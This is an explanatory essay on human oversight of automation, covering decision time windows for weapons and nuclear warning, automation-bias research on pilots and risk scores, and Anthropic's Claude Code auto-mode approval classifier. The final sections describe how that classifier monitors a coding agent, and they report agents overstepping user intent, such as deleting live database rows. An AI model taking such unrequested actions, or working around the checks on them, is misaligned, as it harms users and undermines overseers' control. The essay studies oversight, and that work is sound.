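The experiment supports this only in part. None of its clips lasted five seconds, and seven seconds was enough to count cars but not to judge their speeds. The viewers had no other task and no decision to make. They also came from an engineering university, and engineering students tend to have above-average spatial skills. Lu and colleagues warn that their results may underestimate the time needed, and that no single figure can suit every situation because the time depends on the complexity of the traffic. *Take over!*,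 a follow-up by Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), cites research showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness, which is more than the proposed minimum.

Checking a target can also be harder than checking a road. A driver can see most of what they need to know through the windows, but a targeting system may combine evidence that its operator never sees. The group's article begins with a fictional naval intelligence officer who receives a recommendation to attack a boat, with a confidence score of 94%. She has no time to find out whether the radio signal the system matched to the boat really came from it, and five seconds would not be enough to do so.

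For an upper limit, the group cites research in which soldiers became worse at identifying targets when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. It treats ten seconds as the point at which waiting does real harm. But late information is different from extra time to think. A soldier who spends ten seconds studying current positions may be better informed, as long as the target has not moved.

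*Hands on the Trigger* also argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it, citing the Patriot missile battery that shot down a friendly Tornado jet. By that reasoning, the group's five-second minimum is too short. The group answers that the minimum is necessary for human judgement but does not guarantee it. This is a good argument for having some minimum, since no training or screen design can help an operator who has no time, but a weaker one for setting it at five seconds. The driving research suggests a longer window when the target is not about to strike.

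The proposal's larger weakness is that it leaves open what happens if nobody responds. The group expects that under the rule, the weapon will normally wait until someone authorises the attack. But a weapon that waits five seconds and then fires unless someone cancels would also provide a five-second window, as version B does with a slightly shorter timer. To ensure that the weapon waits for approval, the group would need a second rule under which silence means no attack.

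H.R. 9729, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). That wording sets no minimum time, so a system could meet it while giving the human half a second. A system could also meet a rule that required only a five-second wait with nobody at the screen.

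The exemptions are also risky because they depend on the system identifying its target correctly. If a defensive system mistakes an aircraft for an incoming missile, it will treat the aircraft as exempt from the delay.

### Whether an earlier alert buys time

A forecast can give a person more time to decide by triggering the alert earlier. If a model flags the €40,000 payment at nine in the morning and the bank sends it at five, the manager has eight hours to look into it. Without the forecast, the manager might hear about the new bank details at ten to five. Having the stop ready saves a little more time, since the manager does not have to work out how to block a payment. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, so that drivers have enough time to take over.

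Supporters make the same case for using AI in nuclear early warning. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. If AI can recognise a launch in the sensor data sooner, a country's leaders have longer to decide.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, reply that someone has to check the warning, which may use up the time gained. A system that is highly accurate on average can still be wrong in a particular case. Suppose a detector checks its data once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in every million checks. It would raise a false alarm about every two years. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every alarm so far would have been false.

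AI systems can also make mistakes that people would easily avoid, as researchers have shown by slightly altering images to fool image classifiers. Officers therefore cannot assume that a warning is sound just because a person would have judged the same situation correctly. Finding out why the system raised the alarm may take even longer, because the model's workings are opaque.

The net time leaders gain from an AI alert is *g* − *v*, where *g* is how much earlier the alert comes and *v* is the extra time needed to check it. If the alert comes four minutes sooner and takes three minutes longer to check, leaders gain a minute. Only the extra checking time counts because officers also had to check warnings from older systems, as Petrov did in 1983. Amoroso and colleagues measure neither quantity, and claim only that *v* may equal or exceed *g*.

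Their objection is weak for the payment, where a five-minute telephone call uses almost none of the eight hours, but much stronger for nuclear warning, where the whole window is under half an hour and a mistake could start a war.

### Shortages that organisations create

Amoroso and colleagues call the shortage of time in nuclear warning inherent, because the missile's flight time limits how long people have to decide. They contrast this with induced scarcity, in which superiors pressure people to keep up with the machine. Their example is the Israeli military's reported use of AI-generated target lists in Gaza, where one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target.

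One way to tell inherent from induced scarcity is to ask what would go wrong if the reviewer took longer. The scarcity is inherent if the missile would land, and induced if the only result would be a longer queue. In version B it is induced, because the company chose the three-second limit and the bank would have waited until five o'clock.

Competition makes the distinction harder to draw. A commander whose opponent decides in seconds may have to hurry, even though both sides created the shortage of time by buying faster systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that a five-second minimum would put the United States at a disadvantage against rivals that had none. Amoroso and colleagues want states to restrain the race for faster systems, preferably by treaty, but are not optimistic about getting one.

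Volume can also leave a reviewer short of time, even when no single item is urgent. Suppose a model sends a reviewer 300 items an hour, and each needs 20 seconds. That is 6,000 seconds of work in an hour of 3,600 seconds. The reviewer can cut each review to 12 seconds, or review 180 items properly and let the other 120 through unreviewed. If the 120 wait instead, the backlog after an eight-hour shift is 960 items, or another five hours and 20 minutes of work. A second reviewer would solve the problem, because each would then have 3,000 seconds of work an hour.

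Cutting a review from 20 seconds to 12 may remove most of its value. If the reviewer spends the first 12 seconds reading the model's summary and the last eight looking at the original record, the shorter review leaves no time for an independent check. Similarly, the viewers in the motorway experiment could place the cars about as well after 12 seconds as after 20, but they were worse at judging speeds.

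A model that misses fewer interventions can leave the user less time to judge each prompt. In the earlier example of 800 steps, the hypothetical model that caught 80% of interventions prompted the user 150 times, while the one that caught 95% prompted the user 305 times. If the user has an hour in total, the first model allows 24 seconds per prompt and the second allows less than 12. The user may then let through some of the extra problems that the second model found.

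Even a reviewer with a light workload can run out of time when alerts arrive together. If the window is 30 seconds and each review takes 20, the reviewer can finish one alert in time, but if two arrive at once, the second review ends at 40 seconds, after the default on silence has taken effect. The five-second minimum for weapons has the same flaw, since five simultaneous recommendations would leave the operator one second for each.

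### Acting at the last moment

Fighter aircraft use an automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, like the system in Inagaki's example. It waits as long as it safely can before taking over, which is the opposite of alerting a human early.

The system waits because early warnings had worked badly. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, reported that flying a working aircraft into the ground was still the leading cause of US Air Force aircraft losses after a decade of work on collision avoidance. Research suggested that the main problem was needless warnings, which pilots quickly learned to "tune out". Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a warning early enough to give them time to think will often be a false alarm.

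Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The system leaves the pilot in control until that path is about to come within a set margin of the ground. It then starts the recovery, because any further delay would make a safe recovery impossible.

By this point, a pilot aware of the danger would normally have pulled up, so one who has not is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. We can infer much less from the manager's three seconds of silence in version B. The harm forecast and the intervention forecast also coincide in the pilot's case, since almost any pilot about to hit the ground would want to pull up.

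Pilots insisted on having final authority, so the team testing the automatic ground collision avoidance system originally let them override it at any time. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* quotes Mark Skoog on why that changed. In testing, a 0.3-second override led to the loss of hundreds of feet of altitude, so the team locked pilots out of roll and yaw during a recovery. Pilots can still pull up harder, within the aircraft's limits. They can also cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. A startled pilot is less likely to do either by accident.

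By the early 2020s, the US Air Force and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten F-16 pilots. Some of them might have recovered unaided, but this is unlikely because the system triggers so late. The US Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornet and Growler aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

The payments company could combine an early alert with a late stop. The system would alert the manager at nine, as soon as it made its forecast, and stop the payment just before the bank's five o'clock deadline unless the manager had cleared it. The default would be the same as in version B, but the manager would have eight hours to decide instead of three seconds. The manager would still have to open the alert, and might learn to ignore alerts if most were false.

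## How people respond to an action already prepared

Even with eight hours to consider a prepared stop, a manager may approve one the model proposed by mistake, or overlook a fraudulent payment because the model did not flag it. Researchers call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission, and both are forms of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both errors in people using older automated systems, for example in aviation, and cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. In version B of the payments system, the manager can make an error of commission just by letting a mistaken stop go ahead.

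The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

To measure automation bias, researchers have to separate people whom the advice misled from people who would have been wrong anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a method that Goddard and colleagues suggested in 2012. The method counts the cases in which someone judged correctly, then saw wrong advice and changed their answer. A company can rarely do this with its own records, because an overseer who sees the prepared action straight away never records a first judgement.

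### Why people go along with the machine

One cause is how people monitor automation. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reports that pilots of highly automated aircraft have moved away from scanning all their instruments and instead check particular readings to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect. They will probably notice if the automation leaves out something they asked for, but they have no reason to check whether it has done anything extra.

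Heavy workload narrows people's attention further, to a few conspicuous signs. Olson offers this as one explanation for the crash of an Eastern Airlines jet in the Florida Everglades in 1972. The crew were preoccupied with a burned-out indicator light and did not notice that the aircraft was slowly descending. Very light workload is also harmful, because bored people monitor poorly.

Time pressure has similar effects. A research review cited by Olson found that people under time pressure use less information and tend to stick to one strategy. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected change of approach that left them little time. They typed "R" into the flight computer for a waypoint called Rozo, but the computer matched the letter to a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned almost right round. The crew took nearly a minute to notice the turn,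 and the aircraft hit high ground. It is less clear that time pressure makes people more likely to follow bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence as ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

People also check reliable machines less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a forecaster could therefore let more mistakes through. Suppose 10 of every 100 prepared stops are wrong and the manager catches 8, so 2 go through. If a better forecaster makes only 5 mistakes but the manager catches only 2, then 3 go through.

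Distrusting automation does not necessarily help people catch problems. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots were worse at detecting problems if they had high trust in air traffic control, and also if they had low trust in the automation. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question an instruction. The second result is harder to explain, though a pilot can distrust a machine without knowing where to look for its mistakes.

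Disagreeing with a suggestion often takes more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

Blame may also matter. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. In version B, a manager who cancels the stop and loses €40,000 has visibly caused the loss, while one who lets a mistaken stop take effect has only failed to prevent a late payment. In version A, the fraudulent payment goes out if the manager does nothing. What happens by default therefore affects which mistake feels safer to make.

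### Thirty pilots asked for consent

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well pilots judge the actions they are asked to approve. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation proposed to carry out the instructions, and the pilots could disallow this. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made them object.

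*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides such conflicts into two types. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is at fault. It may clash with another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less than the pilot expected, does more, or carries out the clearance in an undesirable way.

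The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have refused. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson's review gives an example of such an extra action. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete every altitude restriction stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which requires a new descent path. But if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply, and pilots often do not notice that the computer has deleted them. The finance manager could make the same mistake by approving "stop payment to supplier" without knowing that this also suspends next month's payments.

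Pilots who missed a conflict could often have found the relevant information. In one simulator study reported by Olson, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Olson and Sarter, who compared text with graphic displays, attribute the missed conflicts to poor feedback combined with pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do. Olson recommends graphics when a pilot has to combine several numbers, as in judging a descent path.

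Preparing the action can also leave the person knowing less about the situation. When a system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically, pilots were less aware of the aircraft's current state, because they no longer did the work that had kept them informed. They were also less likely to notice the impossible "descent". Once the aircraft unexpectedly began to climb, they responded late or tried to fix a working autopilot.

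Experience did not reliably help pilots detect bad behaviour by the system that handled clearances. Those with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft were the least likely to detect it. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet flown enough to make up for it. A second crew member catches relatively few errors, because both pilots have a similar picture of the situation.

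All eight descents contained a conflict. Pilots meet such conflicts much less often on ordinary flights and may be less alert to them there.

### Stepping in too early or too late

Management by exception spares people constant requests for approval, but they have to work out when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), studied proposals to let aircraft choose their own routes, with controllers intervening only in exceptional situations. Four working air traffic controllers, who averaged almost 14 years' experience, joined a pilot and a flight dispatcher to talk through imagined incidents.

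In one incident, two streams of traffic were about to cross. One aircraft had just reported starting to climb when its radio and altitude reporting failed. Nobody knew how high it was, or whether it would land nearby or continue to its home base. The group considered four responses.

| Proposed response | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all incoming aircraft | "A mad scramble", with aircraft possibly twice as far apart as necessary |
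| Have every aircraft announce its manoeuvres first | Too many messages in the middle of an emergency |
| Take control of only the leading aircraft | Aircraft under different rules would share the same airspace, which could push them closer together |
| Warn the others about the silent aircraft | Nobody could say what it was going to do |

The controllers could not agree on any of these, and one eventually asked whether they had to do anything at all.

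Dekker and Woods argue that controllers face a double bind that no amount of training or experience can remove. If they intervene early, they cannot tell which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many of them, which is hard to justify and creates a lot of work. If they wait for better evidence, they have time to give detailed instructions to only a few.

The researchers wanted participants to explore as many possibilities as possible, so they used still radar pictures and set no time limit. Participants therefore had to imagine being short of time. The study explains how the dilemma arises but cannot measure how often controllers would make the wrong decision.

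Adding an alarm does not solve the problem, because someone has to choose its threshold. If the threshold is low, the alarm sounds before the controller can tell whether the danger is real, and if it is high, the controller has to take over a situation that is already getting worse. Dekker and Woods would prefer the machine to report continuously how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that a person can investigate any difficulty before having to take over.

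They also distinguish an anomaly, which is something unusual in the process, from an exception, which is a judgement that those in charge are not handling the anomaly well. A supplier's new bank details are an anomaly, but the manager does not need to step in if an accounts clerk is already on the phone to the supplier. A model given only payment data cannot detect that call.

Practice may not teach people when to intervene. If a controller intervenes early, nobody finds out whether there would have been a collision, just as treating a patient early can make a correct warning look false. Dekker and Woods expect controllers to drift towards waiting, have a close call, and return to acting early.

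### When approval is no safer than a veto

Whether approval is safer than a veto depends on what people do with the proposals they do not think about. Suppose the payments model prepares 100 stops, 90 right and 10 mistaken. The manager properly considers a random half and judges 80% of those correctly. The table shows the average results.

| Arrangement | Mistaken stops made | Right stops not made |
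|---|---|---|
| Consent; the manager ignores the other 50 | 1 | 54 |
| Consent; the manager approves the other 50 out of habit | 6 | 9 |
| Exception; the manager ignores the other 50 | 6 | 9 |

If the manager approves out of habit, consent gives the same results as exception. If the manager ignores the other proposals, consent prevents five more mistaken stops but lets through 45 more payments that the system should have stopped. If *F* is again the loss from a mistaken intervention and *M* the loss from a missed one, consent is better only if 5*F* > 45*M*, so *F* must be more than nine times *M*. This favours allowing a veto when the system stops payments and requiring approval before it launches strikes.

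The calculation assumes the manager pays equal attention under both arrangements. Having to approve each stop might make the manager look more carefully, or it might tire them.

Neither arrangement makes it easy to change a prepared action. In Olson and Sarter's survey of pilots, described earlier, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. A manager who would rather pay half the invoice now and the rest after a phone call may accept the prepared stop on the whole payment because it takes one click.

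### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how advice changes people's judgements in a simple military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. An AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep their own answer or change it. The adviser was described as extensively tested in some rounds and as still in testing in others.

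Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI rely on it too much, though switching is not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Describing the AI as well tested increased switching by only 1.7 percentage points.

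Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer from the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group barely distinguished between the two.

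Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish this, because the cadets were volunteers and took the survey in 2025, three years after the comparison group.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This probably overstates how much the cadets distrusted the AI. The 45% is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those, so the figure would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine-tenths of the correct advice. Yet they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice. Many of the "rejections" were probably cases where a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

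In both experiments, participants gave an answer before they saw the advice. An overseer who sees a prepared stop before forming a judgment has no earlier answer to defend, and may follow wrong advice more often than these participants did.

### Risk scores for defendants

Advice can also affect people differently depending on whom they are judging. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people online to estimate how likely defendants were to be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants and earned more for accurate estimates. Some randomly chosen participants also saw a risk score from a model trained on past cases.

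The researchers calculated the score's influence on predictions about each defendant as

*I* = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*),

where *c* is the average estimate from people who did not see the score, *t* is the average from people who did, and *r* is the score itself. If people without the score say 40%, the score is 20%, and people who see it say 30%, then *I* is 0.5, because the score moved them halfway.

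People who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and the more confident participants tended to do worse. When the score suggested a higher risk, it raised participants' estimates 25.9% more for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score when the defendant was black. The model did not use race, but participants could see it in the profiles, so adding a human introduced a bias that testing the model alone would not have revealed.

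The participants were not judges, and real judges sometimes make little use of such tools. Green and Chen cite a study of Kentucky, which began requiring risk scores in bail decisions in 2011. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back. Judges may sometimes be right to ignore a score, because they may have information that the model lacks.

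Risk scores can still help. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting them for bail and loan decisions. Almost all of them made people's predictions more accurate, but people never adjusted their reliance on the score to its performance. This is a serious weakness in an overseer, who has to catch the model's mistakes. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) also warn that giving such scores to public servants could shift public policy without democratic debate.

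### A change that accuracy does not reveal

Advice can change how much evidence people require before they act without changing how often they are right. For example, two managers might each review 100 fraudulent and 100 honest payments. One stops 70 of the fraudulent payments and 10 of the honest ones. The other stops 90 fraudulent payments and 30 honest ones. Each makes 160 correct decisions out of 200, but the second manager acts on weaker evidence.

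Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, measures this difference as

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*A*)].

Here *H* is the share of fraudulent payments stopped, *A* is the share of honest payments stopped, and *z* converts each share to a position on the normal curve. The cautious manager's *c* is about +0.38, and the other manager's is about −0.38.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this measure to people working with AI. Participants kept a cautious threshold without recommendations, but designs that provided recommendations lowered it. Experts were better than novices at telling the cases apart, but their thresholds shifted just as much. A company that measured only its managers' accuracy could miss such a shift, even if many more suppliers were paid late as a result.

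### What reduces the errors

Asking people to decide before they see the advice is one of the better-supported remedies for over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced it. However, some participants in the aircraft experiments decided first and still switched to wrong answers. Deciding first also gives up much of the time that a prepared action saves, and it would be impossible in a three-second window. In the payments system, if the manager sees only payments that the model flags for stopping, being asked about a payment reveals the advice. The company would have to mix in payments that the model did not flag, which would also help it find any that the model missed.

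Showing evidence instead of a command might avoid the shift in threshold, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance. It also reports that they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Showing the supplier's old and new account numbers side by side, with the phone number from the original contract, gives the manager something to check. A fluent paragraph about why the payment looks suspicious may only make the manager more likely to accept the stop.

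Many systems ask for a reason only when a person rejects the advice. In the data-labelling experiment, people were less likely to correct the AI when doing so took extra effort, so this design probably encourages agreement. Asking for a reason either way would make the effort more equal. The reason should be something the manager has to look up, such as the date the bank details changed, because people can write "looks suspicious" without opening the invoice.

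A company can also plant known errors among the prepared actions, as experimenters do, and count how many the manager catches. The measured rate is imprecise unless the company plants many errors. If the manager catches 15 out of 20, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. With 150 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 69% to 81%. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that planted errors might also keep people alert, because they make the aid's accuracy appear to vary. But if there are too many, the manager could learn to reject good advice. The company must also make sure that a planted error has no effect if the manager misses it.

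Automation needs to reduce work at busy moments for the reduction to help. Olson reports that cockpit automation tends to reduce pilots' work while cruising, when they have little to do, and increase it during departure and arrival, when they are already busy. A payments tool would do the same if it handled quiet days by itself and sent the manager dozens of prepared stops on the last afternoon of the month. Because people monitor poorly, Olson recommends putting more effort into catching errors while someone is instructing the automation. For the €40,000 payment, that would mean calling the supplier when the new bank details arrive, before there is a payment to stop.

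## When a classifier approves in the user's place

Planted errors and clearer screens are meant to keep the overseer alert. Two makers of coding agents have instead moved most routine approvals from the user to an approval classifier, a model that judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. The better documented system is auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its original mode, it asks the user before almost every change or command, which can mean hundreds of prompts a day. Users start approving them without paying attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. Some users avoided the prompts by turning on a setting called "dangerously skip permissions".

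Auto mode began that month as a preview for teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as less risky than skipping permissions, but still not safe enough to use without an isolated environment. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, a change Anthropic had announced a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It has since become the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The classifier now allows or blocks commands that used to wait for the user, so most users are in the position of the manager in version C.

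### The path of a command

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, sets out the order in which Claude Code checks a proposed action:

1. Fixed rules come first. The user may have written rules that allow certain commands, refuse them or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule so broad that almost anything could run under it, such as one covering every Python command.
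2. Actions that only read information go ahead, and so do most edits to files in the project folder. Programmers can usually undo such edits, because version control keeps earlier copies.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests. Its first stage is a fast filter that gives a yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt.
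4. If the filter flags the action, a second stage reasons about it step by step and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again.

The second stage uses reasoning to remove false alarms. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. At those rates, an agent would reach its limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions with the filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. But the second stage also releases some actions that the filter was right to flag. On a set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages.

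The classifier works from a trimmed record of the session, mainly the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes the results of commands because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

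The classifier applies written rules about what is dangerous and what counts as permission, rather than learning from a particular overseer's past interventions as the Atari Blocker did.

### Who writes the rules

Anthropic wrote the part of the classifier's instructions that covers how to work out what a command would do, how to interpret the user's wishes and in what order to apply the rules. Users cannot change that part or the limits of three and 20 blocks. They can change four lists, which Anthropic supplies already filled in.

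| List | What it contains | Can a specific request from the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The code repositories, websites and storage that count as trusted | Not applicable |
| Hard blocks | Actions to refuse always, such as sending private data outside | No |
| Soft blocks | Risky actions, such as changing a live system | Yes |
| Exceptions | Routine actions that a soft block would otherwise catch | Not applicable |

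To authorise an action under a soft block, the user's request has to name it. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but "clean up the repo" does not. Users can also forbid an action in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier treats this as a reason to block until the user withdraws the instruction, though the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation.

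Anthropic's policy applies by default, but users can weaken it considerably by rewriting the lists. According to Anthropic, replacing the hard blocks without keeping the defaults removes the built-in rule against sending data out. An organisation can impose entries that its developers cannot delete, but a developer's exception can still override the organisation's soft block. For anything that must never run, Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule, which takes effect before the classifier runs.

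Users can keep some decisions for themselves by writing a rule that always triggers an approval prompt. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails because he did not want the agent contacting people on his behalf.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic commissioned an experiment to compare the classifier with people answering prompts. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in an environment made for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

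The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two blocked, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

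Requiring approval from both the classifier and the human tester would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

The testers also blocked only 5.2% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 14.6% of those it caught, probably because some harmful commands were hard for both to recognize. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 misses instead of six.

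Giving the testers the final say would have been much worse. If every block had needed the tester's agreement, and the testers had answered as they did in the study, they would have lifted 800 of the classifier's 937 blocks.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but those who clicked through prompts fastest may have been more likely to reach 50, so part of the decline may reflect which testers got that far.

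The experiment has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a destructive command and may have read less carefully than a programmer whose own work was at risk. However, knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate from the study alongside the 89%, so readers cannot tell how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

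### Would people attend better to fewer prompts?

The testers saw the dangerous command in a stream of routine ones. Someone who received only a few flagged commands a day might examine each one properly, so the table may understate how much a human could add.

An experiment gives this idea little support so far. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 members of the public supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused all 18 actions, while a second group saw only the 10 that a model had picked out, including all seven unrequested ones.

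People who saw every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Those who saw the shorter list approved 46.1%, even though most of their prompts were for unrequested actions. Some people may have wanted the actions they approved, since more than 80% of each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Ten prompts in about ten minutes is also far more frequent than one or two in a working day.

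The case for sending people fewer prompts also has a theoretical version. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability after *ℓ* reviews is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With *C* set at 25 and 125 mostly difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer saw everything, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%. As Turan acknowledges, the result that more review can be less safe follows from the assumed fatigue. The assumption that people start out perfect is also generous, since Anthropic's testers started at 17%.

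No experiment has yet had people work on their own projects while seeing only the rare commands that a classifier flags, along with the reason for each flag.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

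These percentages are shares of flagged sessions only, so they are hard to compare across modes. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would contain serious harm, so serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode despite its lower percentage. Anthropic does not say how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

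Users also chose their own mode at the time, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto whom Vorwerck interviewed, leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each step by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because the work is riskier. The experiment with paid testers avoids this problem because the testers and the classifier received the same commands.

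Manual mode in these comparisons also includes users who don't review every command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Auto mode is mostly an alternative to these practices, and less often to reading every command.

### Mistaking a request for permission

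In each of the 52 dangerous actions, Claude was trying to help but went further than the user wanted. Such actions are harder to spot than obviously destructive commands. The classifier let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

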